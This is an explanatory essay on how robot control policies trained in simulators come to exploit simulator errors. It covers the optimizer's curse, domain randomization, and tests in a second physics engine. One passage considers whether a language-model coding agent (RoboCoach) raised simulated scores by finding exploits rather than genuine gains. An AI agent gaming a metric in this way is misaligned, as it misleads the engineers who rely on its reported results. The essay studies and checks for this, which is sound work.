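The third simulator predicted MuJoCo's physics better than the released one over 1 and 100 steps, although a good policy often fell inside it. Singh trained new policies in the second simulator, where imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one. The penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode at once. This failure came from a badly specified reward rather than a simulator exploit. Singh also found that the training of these simulators gave too little weight to some important quantities, such as body tilt,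 and made only a tenth to a fifth of one pass over the data. The experiment therefore does not show that adding data would fail if the simulator were well trained.

For the last remedy, Singh trained the released simulator a little further on MuJoCo data, making 18 versions and training two or three policies in each. All 18 predicted MuJoCo's motion better than the original over one and eight steps, but in 13 most of the policies failed. At the original learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, the simulator no longer produced policies that walked after 20 further training steps. Two of the simulators trained for only five further steps each produced one policy that walked better than the released simulator's and one that walked worse, so on average they about matched it. Choosing the three simulators with the lowest error over one or eight steps would have selected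 only failures.

How well the ETH team's policy followed its commands inside each simulator was a better predictor of how well policies trained in that simulator walked in MuJoCo, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. This test requires a policy that already walks. Because all the simulators compared were variants of the released one, it may also have measured only how far each had changed from that original.

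### A humanoid trained through a learned model

A learned simulator can also produce policies that work on hardware. Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *SuperMimic*, trained a controller for the Unitree G1, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, to copy recorded human movements. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The current policy controls 4,096 robots in MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. The program stores the results and discards the oldest ones.
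2. The network trains on short stretches of these data, predicting eight steps ahead from its own output.
3. The policy trains on imagined runs of 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds, which begin from stored states. A second network estimates the reward that would follow.

The imagined runs are more than ten times faster than runs in MuJoCo Warp. The network is also differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each command would alter the imagined reward. The policy update uses this calculation directly instead of estimating the effect from many random trials. Li and colleagues had tried a similar update on the Robotic World Model, but it produced chaotic movements, which they attributed to the abrupt changes in force when a foot touches the ground. The humanoid's success suggests that the method can work despite such contacts.

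After three hours of training on one graphics processor, the policy failed on 25 of 129,514 movements in a conventional simulator. After 9.8 hours on two processors, the new method failed on none. An earlier controller, trained for a week on 128 processors without a learned simulator, failed on 179. Both methods had trained on these movements, so the test did not measure how they would handle new ones. But it took place outside the learned simulator, so the policy's success did not depend on the network's errors.

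Liao and colleagues then ran a single policy on a real G1, which performed a skipping jump, a side roll, a 90-degree flip and a 360-degree flip. They do not report how many attempts the robot made or how often it failed.

### Design differences

The two systems that worked on real robots had several things in common that Singh's first rebuilt simulators lacked:

| | Robotic World Model | Singh's first rebuilds | SuperMimic |
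|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6 million simulated transitions | 7,991 simulated transitions | About 4 million recent transitions at a time |
| New data while the policy trained | Yes | No | Yes |
| Examples of failure in the data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length of imagined runs | 100 steps | 100 steps | 32 steps |
| Where the policies ran afterwards | Real robots | MuJoCo | MuJoCo and a real robot |

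Continual refitting is probably the most important difference. If a policy finds a movement that succeeds only because the network is wrong, it will soon try that movement in the conventional simulator too. The failure then enters the training data, and the network learns to predict it. Li and colleagues saw signs of this process. Early in training, the imagined reward rose above the reward from the conventional simulator, which they attribute to the policy exploiting small errors in the network. The gap later narrowed.

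The new data have to come from the policy being trained. Singh's last remedy also trained the network on fresh MuJoCo data, but Singh collected the data beforehand and kept the network fixed while a new policy trained inside it. The network's errors therefore went uncorrected when that policy reached states the data did not cover.

Short imagined runs limit how far the policy can drift from the stored states and how much error can build up. When Liao and colleagues lengthened the runs from 64 to 128 steps, training took nearly three times as long to reach a target score, and the final score fell. But long gradient calculations can also slow training and lower the score, even when the policy isn't exploiting the simulator's errors. Short runs are not essential, since the original Robotic World Model succeeded with runs of 100 steps.

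The task may also have helped prevent exploitation. A policy that must copy a recorded movement loses reward as soon as its body strays from it, and the episode ends if the hips are more than 25 centimetres too high or too low. A policy that only has to reach a commanded speed can choose from many more movements, including some that the network predicts badly. The humanoid's network makes a single definite prediction each time, so randomness, which had helped in Doom, was not necessary here.

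Liao and colleagues did not train a version without refitting, so they cannot say how much each design choice contributed. Refitting also requires a place where the policy can fail safely. In the ETH team's simulated experiments, the robot failed more than 20 times on average while the policy and the network learned together, which could have damaged a real ANYmal. Both teams therefore took their training data from conventional simulators, and a network that learns from MuJoCo also learns MuJoCo's errors. To guard against those errors, Liao and colleagues varied the floor's friction, the joints' calibration and the torso's centre of mass, as they would have done without a learned simulator.

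## Why testing in the training simulator misses exploits

A test in the training simulator contains the same errors as the training did, and training has already favoured the policies that those errors help. In the audit of the ANYmal D simulator, policies that almost never fell inside a learned simulator fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. More test episodes inside the learned simulator would have produced the same good scores. Testing can miss exploits in the same way when the training simulator is a physics engine.

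### Real score plus simulator error

Let $S(\pi)$ be the average score of a policy $\pi$ in its training simulator, over so many episodes that luck no longer matters, and let $R(\pi)$ be its average score on the real robot. The difference is the simulator error for that policy, $e(\pi)$, meaning the total effect of the simulator's mistakes on its score:

$$S(\pi) = R(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

The error is positive if the simulator makes the task easier than it is in reality and negative if it makes the task harder. It varies between policies because each one puts the robot in different situations. In Habitat, for example, sliding along walls helps a robot that presses against them but not one that keeps to the middle of the room.

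Training raises the sum, and an extra five points of $e$ count for as much as an extra five points of $R$. Between two policies A and B, training favours B whenever

$$e(B) - e(A) > R(A) - R(B)$$

If policy B succeeds 20 percentage points less often than policy A on the real robot, B still scores higher in simulation when the simulator inflates B's success rate by over 20 points more than A's.

### A thousand equally good policies

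Suppose an engineer has 1,000 policies, each of which would succeed in 60% of attempts on the real robot. The simulator's errors in estimating their success rates are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best policy in simulation therefore scores about 92%, although it is no better than the others on the real robot.

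Engineers usually retest a winning policy with fresh random seeds, the numbers that fix a simulator's random choices, such as starting positions and sensor noise. This corrects for scores inflated by luck, not by simulator errors. Even in a perfect simulator, if 1,000 policies each had a true success rate of 60% and ran 100 trials, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The luckiest would score about 75%, then fall back to about 60% on new trials.

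| | Perfect simulator, 100 trials per policy | Flawed simulator, unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy when chosen | about 75% | about 92% |
| Same policy, fresh seeds | 60% | about 92% |
| Same policy, real robot | 60% | 60% |

The policy scores 92% again with a new seed because the seed changes neither the policy nor the simulator error it exploits. Testing in new rooms or with new objects doesn't help either, unless the error is absent there. For example, if robots can slide along the walls of every simulated building, their scores in an unfamiliar building will be inflated too.

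Real policies also differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. If real scores and simulator errors both follow bell curves and are independent, the expected real share of the lead is

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of the real scores and the errors. The next table gives the expected result of choosing the best of 1,000 policies whose real success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points:

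| Standard deviation of the simulator errors | Winner in simulation | Winner on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 82% | 82% |
| 2 points | 83% | 82% |
| 5 points | 86% | 79% |
| 10 points | 96% | 73% |

As the simulator gets less accurate, the winner scores higher in simulation and lower on the robot. Even in the last row, the winner still beats the average policy by 23 points on the robot, so choosing by simulated score is much better than choosing at random.

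### The optimizer's curse

The same effect appears wherever people choose among options by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst might rank investments by expected profit. They showed that the chosen option should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate happens to be too high.

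The size of the effect depends on how different the options really are. Smith and Winkler calculated it for three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. A simulation mistake made their original figures too low, and their 2007 correction gives these values:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
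|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When one option is clearly better, the errors seldom change the choice, and the winner's estimate is nearly right.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which adjust each estimate before anyone compares it with the others. In the bell-curve example, this means multiplying a policy's lead over the average by the real share. If errors and real differences are equally large, a simulated score of 96% among policies averaging 50% becomes an estimate of 73%. To make the adjustment, an engineer has to measure the size of the simulator errors by running several policies on the robot, as Kadian and colleagues did with their nine navigation policies.

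Running the same simulator again provides no independent information about its physics. By contrast, an analyst who is suspicious of a winning option can often estimate its value again from independent information, and the new error will be as likely to be negative as positive.

### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, credit a 1989 paper by Hobbs and Hepenstal with proving that optimization is optimistically biased for a class of simpler problems. They apply similar reasoning to robot policies trained with domain randomization on a limited number of simulator settings.

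Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the expected score of a policy with parameters $\theta$ in a simulator with settings $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delays. Training uses $n$ randomly drawn settings and maximises the average score over them, $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$. The simulation optimization bias is

$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

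The first term is the best score any policy can reach on the drawn settings, averaged over many possible draws. The second is the best average score a single policy can reach over all possible settings. The bias is never negative, because the best policy for a particular draw scores at least as well on that draw as the policy that is best over all settings.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who may be on Mars or Venus and wants to fly as low as possible. The policy is one number, the extension of the spring, and it must suit both planets. When the setting was tuned on 30 random draws of the planet, its estimated flight was about 0.9 metres lower than any setting could achieve on average. This bias shrank steadily as the number of draws increased.

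Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a real training problem, since the best possible policy is unknown. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how far a policy falls short of others trained for the same settings, which they call the optimality gap. On average, this estimate is at least as large as the bias. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It trains a candidate policy on a set of randomly drawn simulators.
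2. It copies the candidate several times and trains each copy further on its own new set of simulators. These copies are the reference policies.
3. It runs the candidate and each reference in the reference's simulators, with identical starting states and sensor noise, and records the difference in score.
4. Where a reference does worse than the candidate, it looks for a better reference, and otherwise counts the difference as zero.
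5. It resamples the recorded differences many times to calculate a plausible upper limit on their average. If the limit is too high, it starts again with more simulators.

Muratore and colleagues tested the resulting policies on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained with a single group of simulator settings solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained on randomized simulators mostly worked. This is good evidence that training on one model can produce brittle policies, but it does not show which simulator error caused the failures. The researchers suspected friction in the ball machine but did not train new policies with different friction values to check.

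The definition also leaves out the real robot, since it compares some simulated settings with all simulated settings. The estimate therefore predicts real performance only if the robot lies within the range of those settings, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. They attributed a larger sim-to-real gap on the cart to effects missing from their model, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses the term in a broader sense, closer to $e(\pi)$, for the overestimate that arises when training data come from a different environment than the one where the policy will run.

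### A walking robot mapped in simulation and reality

The error $e(\pi)$ is usually known for only a few policies, because measuring it requires running them on the real robot. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, measured it across almost the whole range of a simple controller. Their small four-legged robot had eight motors that each swung back and forth in a wave. The controller used two numbers between 0 and 1 to set the pattern for all eight. The score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds.

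The researchers first used an evolutionary algorithm to find good controllers in the simulator Bullet and ran the winners on the robot. Over ten repetitions, the winners covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the robot. The simulator overestimated the distance by an average of 883 millimetres, about two-thirds of the simulated distance. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, so some winners probably worked reasonably well while others barely moved the robot.

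They then ran 5,500 controllers in simulation and 5,500 on the robot, which took more than 15 hours of real walking. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real map had only one important peak. In one corner of the simulated map, controllers scored very well in Bullet and very badly on the robot. Elsewhere, many controllers covered more than 900 millimetres in both, and their gaits looked alike.

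The robot's best possible walking distance was about 1,500 millimetres both in simulation and in reality. However, the simulator was often wrong about which controllers would reach that distance, and an engineer who compared only the two maximum distances would have missed this.

Mouret and colleagues responded by giving the search two goals, a long simulated distance and high transferability, meaning that the simulated and real movements match closely. A small statistical model predicted transferability from three features of the simulated run: the distance, the average height of the body and the final heading. Height helps because simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically when they hit the ground. Every 20 generations, the researchers ran one new controller on the robot, chosen to be as different as possible from the others, and updated the model. The search evaluated 40 controllers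 in each of 200 generations but used only about ten real tests.

Walking far in simulation conflicted with walking the same way on the robot. The controllers that the method chose fell short of the 1,500-millimetre maximum in simulation, but they covered nearly the same distance on the robot as they had in simulation. They also walked further on the robot than controllers from every other method tried, including a search that used 20 tests directly on the robot. According to the researchers, the fastest simulated gaits were often unstable and relied on unrealistic effects, and small errors in simulating foot slippage matter most when a robot is close to falling.

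This experiment shows more directly than most that a search can select for simulator errors that make gaits look better than they are, since the researchers could see where on the map the simulator went wrong. It doesn't identify the faulty physics. The researchers name inaccurate contact as the main cause, but they did not correct it and repeat the search, so the failures could include gaits that were merely fragile.

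### What domain randomization can remove

Domain randomization makes some errors less useful to a policy. To see which ones, split the simulator error into a part $c(\pi)$ that is the same under every setting and a part $d(\pi, \xi)$ that changes with the setting and averages zero. A policy's average score over $n$ settings is then

$$\bar{S}(\pi) = R(\pi) + c(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(\pi, \xi_i)$$

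The last term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a policy that gains from one friction value loses that advantage under another. The shared error $c$ stays the same size no matter how many settings the engineer adds.

In the example of 1,000 equally good policies, suppose that the shared part has a standard deviation of 6 points and the varying part 8. Together they give the original 10. The best simulated score now depends on the number of settings:

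| Settings per policy | Best simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 4 | 83% | 60% |
| 25 | 80% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 60% |

Randomization removes about 13 of the 32 points of inflation, and randomizing the first few settings accounts for most of that reduction. The other 19 points come from errors that no setting changes, such as a missing motor delay or a rule that lets parts overlap.

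Mathematical guarantees for randomization have the same limit. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a policy trained with randomization loses little compared with the best policy for the real environment. The loss grows more slowly than the length of the task, so the loss per step shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. But the proof assumes that the real environment matches one of the simulators in the set, which is false if every simulator leaves out part of the physics.

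*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit of varying a simulator's parameters for walking robots. Changing the mass, friction or damping has the same effect as adding some extra torque at the joints, but the simulator's equations restrict what that torque can look like. If the equations have no term for the elastic twisting of a gearbox, for example, no choice of mass or damping will reproduce it.

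Their alternative adds torques from a small neural network to the simulated joints. The network gets new random weights in every episode, so the policy trains against a different pattern of errors each time. The researchers tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 180 centimetres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. In MuJoCo, they added springs to the joints, which training had not included, and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 metres per second. Policies trained with ordinary randomization averaged zero, and two of the three collapsed. Those trained with the random networks averaged 0.36 metres per second.

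Policies from every method tested walked on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell, while every policy trained with random networks kept walking. This supports the argument that ordinary randomization leaves some conditions uncovered. It doesn't show that the falling policies had exploited simulator errors, because a robot can fall on a soft mat just because it has never walked on one.

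Measurements from the robot can also narrow the gap. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* describes a method that adjusts the randomization ranges according to how well policies score on the real robot. This uses $R(\pi)$ in training, but the comparison with other methods took 700 real runs.

### Policies that transfer anyway

Training does not always find the simulator errors that would most inflate a policy's score, since many policies work on real robots without adjustment. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drone-racing policies that learned largely in simulation and beat human champions, even though racing pushes a drone close to its limits.

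Some policies don't need randomization at all. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed physics. Their policies worked on the real robot without further adjustment, although an earlier team had failed to transfer similar gaits to the same model of robot that way. While trotting, the real robot stayed upright with 10 extra kilograms on its back, compared with about 9 in simulation, and tolerated 16 milliseconds of latency, compared with about 17. It managed only 4 degrees uphill, compared with 11 in simulation.

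The researchers attribute the earlier failure to the policy's design. The earlier controller had much stiffer joints (a gain of 220, compared with 40 in theirs) and did not receive an estimate of the body's speed. In their tests, randomization alone did not make up for such design choices. They conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, and that unnecessary randomization can make a robot over-cautious. For safety, they tested only one policy per gait on hardware.

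The policies trained on up to 240 million simulated steps, so long training does not always lead to exploits. The reward scored the robot on how closely it followed a prescribed stepping pattern, and the policy only adjusted that pattern. There was little to gain from unusual movements, which may explain the lack of exploits.

Robot policies that AI agents developed on their own also kept their gains on physical robots. *From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboCoach, a system in which a language model writes and runs training code, studies the results and videos of the robot, and revises the code. The agent records every attempt and can go back to the best one. On 32 simulated tasks, agents based on seven language models averaged 73% success, compared with 60% for the expert-written code supplied with the simulators.

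This process adds another layer of selection, since the agent chooses among training methods as well as policies. An agent that raised simulated scores by finding exploits should have produced little improvement on real robots. Lei and colleagues tested this with four tasks on real arms:

| Task | Simulation, expert's version | Simulation, agent's version | Robot, expert's version | Robot, agent's version |
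|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana on a plate | 72% | 77% | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Stack a cube | 35% | 51% | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Put a container on a plate | 63% | 77% | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 41% | 49% | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Average | 53% | 64% | 51% | 68% |

The agents improved every task both in simulation, by an average of 11 points, and on the robot, by an average of 17. Across 56 runs each, the expert versions succeeded 32 times and the agents' versions 42 times. Two equally good sets of policies would differ by this much about 7% of the time, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

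The result is weaker evidence about simulator exploits. For the container and hammer tasks, the real-robot policies learned only from real recordings, so they had no training simulator to exploit. For the banana and cube tasks, the training data came mostly from one simulator and the simulated scores from another. On the real robot, the agents' versions succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts instead of 6. The agents also saw videos of real attempts and kept the version that worked best, so they were partly selecting for real performance.

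### When selection pressure is strong enough to matter

Simulator errors matter more when the real differences between policies are small. Early in training, some policies can barely stand and others can walk, so an error of a few points seldom changes which one scores highest. Later, the remaining policies all walk well and differ by only a point or two, so the same error can change which one scores highest. Extra training can then raise the simulated score while barely improving performance on the robot, or even making it worse.

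If simulator errors follow a bell curve, the largest error grows only slowly as more policies are searched. The luckiest of 10 policies lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the luckiest of 1,000 about 3.2 and the luckiest of a million about 4.9. But simulator errors often don't follow a bell curve. The simulated cheetah's cartwheel, for example, scored far above its ordinary running. When a few policies have enormous errors, a larger search can find one of them and the score can jump suddenly.

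Training also changes one policy a little at a time rather than drawing policies at random, so it finds an exploit most easily when each small step toward the exploit raises the score. The vibrating feet fit this pattern, but the cartwheel, which began with a fall, did not.

A policy's rewards and the limits on its movement determine how many simulator errors that raise its score it can exploit. The humanoid that copied recorded movements and the Go2 that was penalized for energy use could probably exploit fewer than policies rewarded mainly for speed. A policy can still exploit errors in a task it could solve without them, as happened when the cylinders ended up inside the container wall.

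An engineer can look for the problem by saving policies from several stages of training and running each one on the robot. If the simulated score keeps rising while the real score levels off or falls, the later training has mainly increased $e(\pi)$. With ten real trials per policy, chance alone typically shifts a 60% success rate by about 15 points up or down. The test would therefore expose a collapse like that of the simulated walkers in Bullet, but it would usually miss an error of 10 points.

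## Testing a policy in a second physics engine

In a cross-simulator test, an engineer runs a trained policy, unchanged, in a different physics engine (the test engine) from the one where it trained (the training engine). If the policy relies on an error in the training engine that the test engine lacks, it should do worse in the test engine. Repeating a test in the training engine would repeat that engine's errors, and running every policy on a robot is slower and riskier.

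### Running the test

The test has six steps:

1. Export the policy. The engineer saves the network's weights and the constants that scale its inputs. During training, a policy picks each action at random from a range around its preferred one. As Morgenstein explains in a webinar for the company Humanoid, a policy on a robot uses only the preferred action, so the test should do the same.
2. Match the robot model. Masses, joint limits, joint friction and motor limits should agree. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, took the limits for their humanoid from measurements of how each motor's torque falls with speed.
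3. Match the control rate. The Booster policy sends a command every 20 milliseconds, or every fourth physics step of 5 milliseconds. A test engine with 1-millisecond steps would have to hold each command for 20 steps.
4. Match the observations. The Booster policy receives 72 numbers for each of the last ten control steps. If the two engines list the joints in a different order, the policy may read the left knee as the right one and fall, however good the physics is.
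5. Run the policy without further training. In *UniLab*, a training system for robots, *UniLab* (2026) reports 100 episodes for each pairing of policy and engine. The scoring rules stay the same in both engines, so a change in score reflects the simulation.
6. Compare success, gait and forces. The total force on a foot is safer to compare than the force at each contact point. Le Lidec and colleagues show that when a block rests on its corners, some solvers make the corners push sideways against one another. These forces cancel, so the block stays as still as it would without them.

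One part of the robot model is easy to miss. A motor's spinning rotor resists changes in speed, and the gearbox multiplies this resistance:

$$J_{\text{joint}} = N^2 J_m$$

Here $J_m$ is the rotor's inertia, $N$ is the gear ratio, and $J_{\text{joint}}$ is the extra inertia at the joint. With a gear ratio of 10, a rotor inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² adds 0.005 kg·m² at the joint.

The same setting can produce different behaviour in different engines. *SKooP* (2026) trained a legged robot in Isaac Gym, which sets this extra inertia to zero by default, and reports that zero causes failure in MuJoCo. With 0.005 kg·m², the policy controlled forward and sideways speed about equally well in both engines but followed turning commands less accurately in MuJoCo.

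A test in a second engine can also miss the most likely exploits if engineers simplify it too much. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) describes a policy that learned to grasp mugs by the handle in PhysX and then ran unchanged in another engine, Newton. To keep the contacts stable, the researchers gave the finger pads and handle simpler shapes in Newton and standardised the lift. The policy almost never knocked the mug over as it approached. But a grasping policy would most likely exploit errors in the simulated grip, and the simplified test gives little evidence of whether this one did.

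### Why an exploit should fail in another engine

Let $S_A(\pi)$ be a policy's score in the training engine and $S_B(\pi)$ its score in the test engine. Each is again the real score plus that engine's error, $e_A(\pi)$ or $e_B(\pi)$, so subtracting one from the other removes the real score:

$$S_A(\pi) - S_B(\pi) = e_A(\pi) - e_B(\pi)$$

If a policy scores lower in the test engine than in the training engine, the two engines have different errors in estimating its real-world score. If the scores agree, the errors are about equal, but both could be large.

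Training raises $e_A$ but has no direct way to raise $e_B$. If the errors of the two engines are unrelated, the test engine is as likely to underrate the chosen policy as to overrate it. If they have a correlation of $\rho$ and the same typical size, an error of $e_A$ in the training engine comes with an expected error of $\rho\,e_A$ in the test engine. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies that each succeed 60% of the time on the robot, the best one scored about 92% in simulation. Its expected score in a second engine depends on the correlation:

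| Correlation between the engines' errors | Training engine | Test engine | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 76% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 89% | 60% |
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 60% |

### Four possible outcomes

A policy can pass or fail in the test engine, and it can pass or fail on the robot:

- It passes both tests. The policy probably doesn't depend on an error in the training engine, at least under the conditions tested. The engineer also has some reason to trust the test engine with similar policies.
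- It passes in the test engine but fails on the robot. The two engines may share an omission, or the engineer may have copied a mistake, such as a missing motor delay, into both. The Saturn Lite policy that did best in Webots could walk only backward on the robot.
- It fails in the test engine but works on the robot. The engineer may have matched the models badly, or the test engine may have a fault of its own. The Saturn Lite policy that walked best on the robot jittered and jumped in Webots.
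- It fails both tests. A simulator exploit would produce this result, but so would a policy that is merely fragile. Retraining with the suspected error corrected, as described earlier, helps to tell them apart.

Engineers usually have to interpret the result from the second engine before they have tested the policy on a real robot. A failure is easier to interpret if they have already run a policy that works on the real robot in the same engine, as Joyjeet Singh did with the MuJoCo model of ANYmal D. If that policy also falls, the test set-up is probably wrong.

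The value of a pass depends on how many bad policies the test catches. Suppose that 30 of 100 policies would fail on the robot, and that the test engine rejects 24 of those and wrongly rejects 7 of the 70 good ones. It passes 69 policies, of which 6, or 9%, would fail. If the engines shared most of their errors, the test might catch only 6 of the 30 bad policies while still rejecting 7 good ones. It would then pass 87 policies, of which 24, or 28%, would fail, compared with 30% without the test.

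### The 2020 study

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, ran many cross-simulator tests on standard practice problems. These involved balancing a pole on a cart (in two versions), balancing two linked poles, and making a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" run. They used existing versions of each problem from MuJoCo, Bullet, ODE, or the hand-written equations in OpenAI's Gym software.

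They tried two or three learning algorithms on each problem and trained 100 policies, with different random seeds, for each combination of problem, algorithm and engine. That makes 2,400 policies. Each ran 100 times in every available version of its problem. The table gives average scores for five of the combinations:

| Problem and algorithm | Trained in Bullet, tested in Bullet | Trained in Bullet, tested in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, tested in MuJoCo | Trained in MuJoCo, tested in Bullet |
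|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pole, TD3 | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
| One pole, SAC | 153 | 2 | 199 | 130 |
| Two linked poles, DDPG | 1,488 | 112 | 1,762 | 401 |
| Two linked poles, PPO | 1,855 | 95 | 1,709 | 1,141 |
| Ant, TD3 | 2,012 | −1,407 | 600 | 345 |

The scores of policies trained in Bullet nearly always collapsed in MuJoCo, while policies trained in MuJoCo often kept more than half of their score in Bullet. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from. They didn't test the policies on a robot, so the result doesn't show which engine is closer to reality.

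Many of the failures probably came from badly matched models. In one of the two one-pole problems, a policy earns a point for each step the pole stays up, so a score of 2 means it fell almost at once. Ordinary differences in physics would rarely topple a pole that fast. More likely, the two versions report the pole's position differently or scale the commands differently. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro point out that the Bullet version of the ant has mostly dummy variables, so a policy trained there had never used much of what MuJoCo gave it. In the other one-pole problem, policies trained with PPO in ODE averaged 195 out of 200 there, 118 in Gym and 23 in Bullet. The cart and pole don't need to touch anything else, so errors in contact physics cannot explain the difference.

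The study counts the cheetah as a successful transfer from MuJoCo to Bullet. But the cheetah policies trained in MuJoCo averaged negative scores even in MuJoCo, about −1,000 with one algorithm and −1,490 with the other. They had hardly learned to run, so they had little skill to transfer.

Results also depended on the random seed. The PPO policies that were trained in ODE and averaged 118 in Gym differed only in their seeds, but their scores had a standard deviation of 66. Most reached about 200, and others did badly. One policy's pass or failure is therefore weak evidence about other policies from the same training method.

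### How independent two engines are

Two engines make a good pair if their errors differ. *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared the same models in Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX. Each engine did best on the kind of system it was designed for. MuJoCo was the fastest and most accurate on robots, and ODE was fastest on a scene of 27 capsules that resembled a video game. The three researchers also developed MuJoCo. They measured numerical accuracy, such as how little a result changes with the time step, so an engine can do well on their tests and still differ from a real robot.

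Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared engines with real motion. They used recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses:

| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Average position error, as a share of the cube's width | Average rotation error |
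|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% | 16.5° |

A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18. None of the three engines worked best with that value, probably because the best friction value in each engine made up for other errors in its contact model. The predictions were sensitive to friction, so using the measured 0.18 in all three engines would have made the simulations worse.

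Drake and Bullet had almost the same average errors despite very different contact models. Both produced too little bounce, so the simulated cube sometimes slid when the real one bounced and landed on another face. All three engines predicted some tosses poorly, often when an edge or corner struck the table. The researchers found no property that clearly set these tosses apart.

They also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 real jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot, over the 50 milliseconds around each landing. Both engines reproduced the main motion well. But when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, both made the body twist more than it really did, whatever the contact settings. This is probably because both engines treat each contact as a point, which cannot resist twisting, whereas a real foot touches the ground over an area. A policy could pass in both engines and still handle this part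 of a real landing badly.

Physics engines can share errors because they use the same methods. Le Lidec and colleagues list Bullet, PhysX, ODE and DART as engines whose default solver corrects one contact at a time. In a test with a 1,000-kilogram cube on top of a 1-gram cube, solvers of this type reached their iteration limit before finding a solution, and the cubes moved unrealistically. Solvers that treat all contacts together, as MuJoCo's does, handled the stack much better. A policy that exploits such a failure in PhysX would therefore probably have a better chance of working in Bullet or ODE than in MuJoCo. Several engines, including MuJoCo, Bullet and ODE, also share collision-detection code.

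Even engines that use different methods usually assume that bodies are rigid or nearly so, and a second engine that shares this assumption can't reveal the errors it causes. Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, fitted six rigid-body contact models to recorded impacts and estimated an upper limit on how well any rigid-body model could do on their task.

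Engines can also give different results because of settings such as the time step, rather than their design. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, trained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo with a reward for smooth movement. In one long run, the reward cut joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method, but in Isaac Lab the improvement was only 2.2%, which is within the noise. They then retrained in MuJoCo with physics steps of about 17 milliseconds instead of 3, and joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. They conclude that the time step explains much of the gap between the engines. The MuJoCo improvement was also uncertain, since it shrank to 7.2% when they repeated the training with three seeds. Anyone comparing accelerations or peak forces across engines should therefore first check how much they change with the time step in a single engine.

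Two simulators can differ enough for one to stand in for the real robot when repeated hardware trials are impractical. In *SimEX* (2026), an AI coding agent developed a set of tools for robot tasks in one simulator, then adapted them in a second that it could not inspect. For two groups of tasks, the simulators were MuJoCo and Isaac Sim. At first, the tools almost always failed in the second simulator. But the object models, images and system settings also differed, so the drop in success does not show the effect of physics alone.

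### Humanoid checks in 2026

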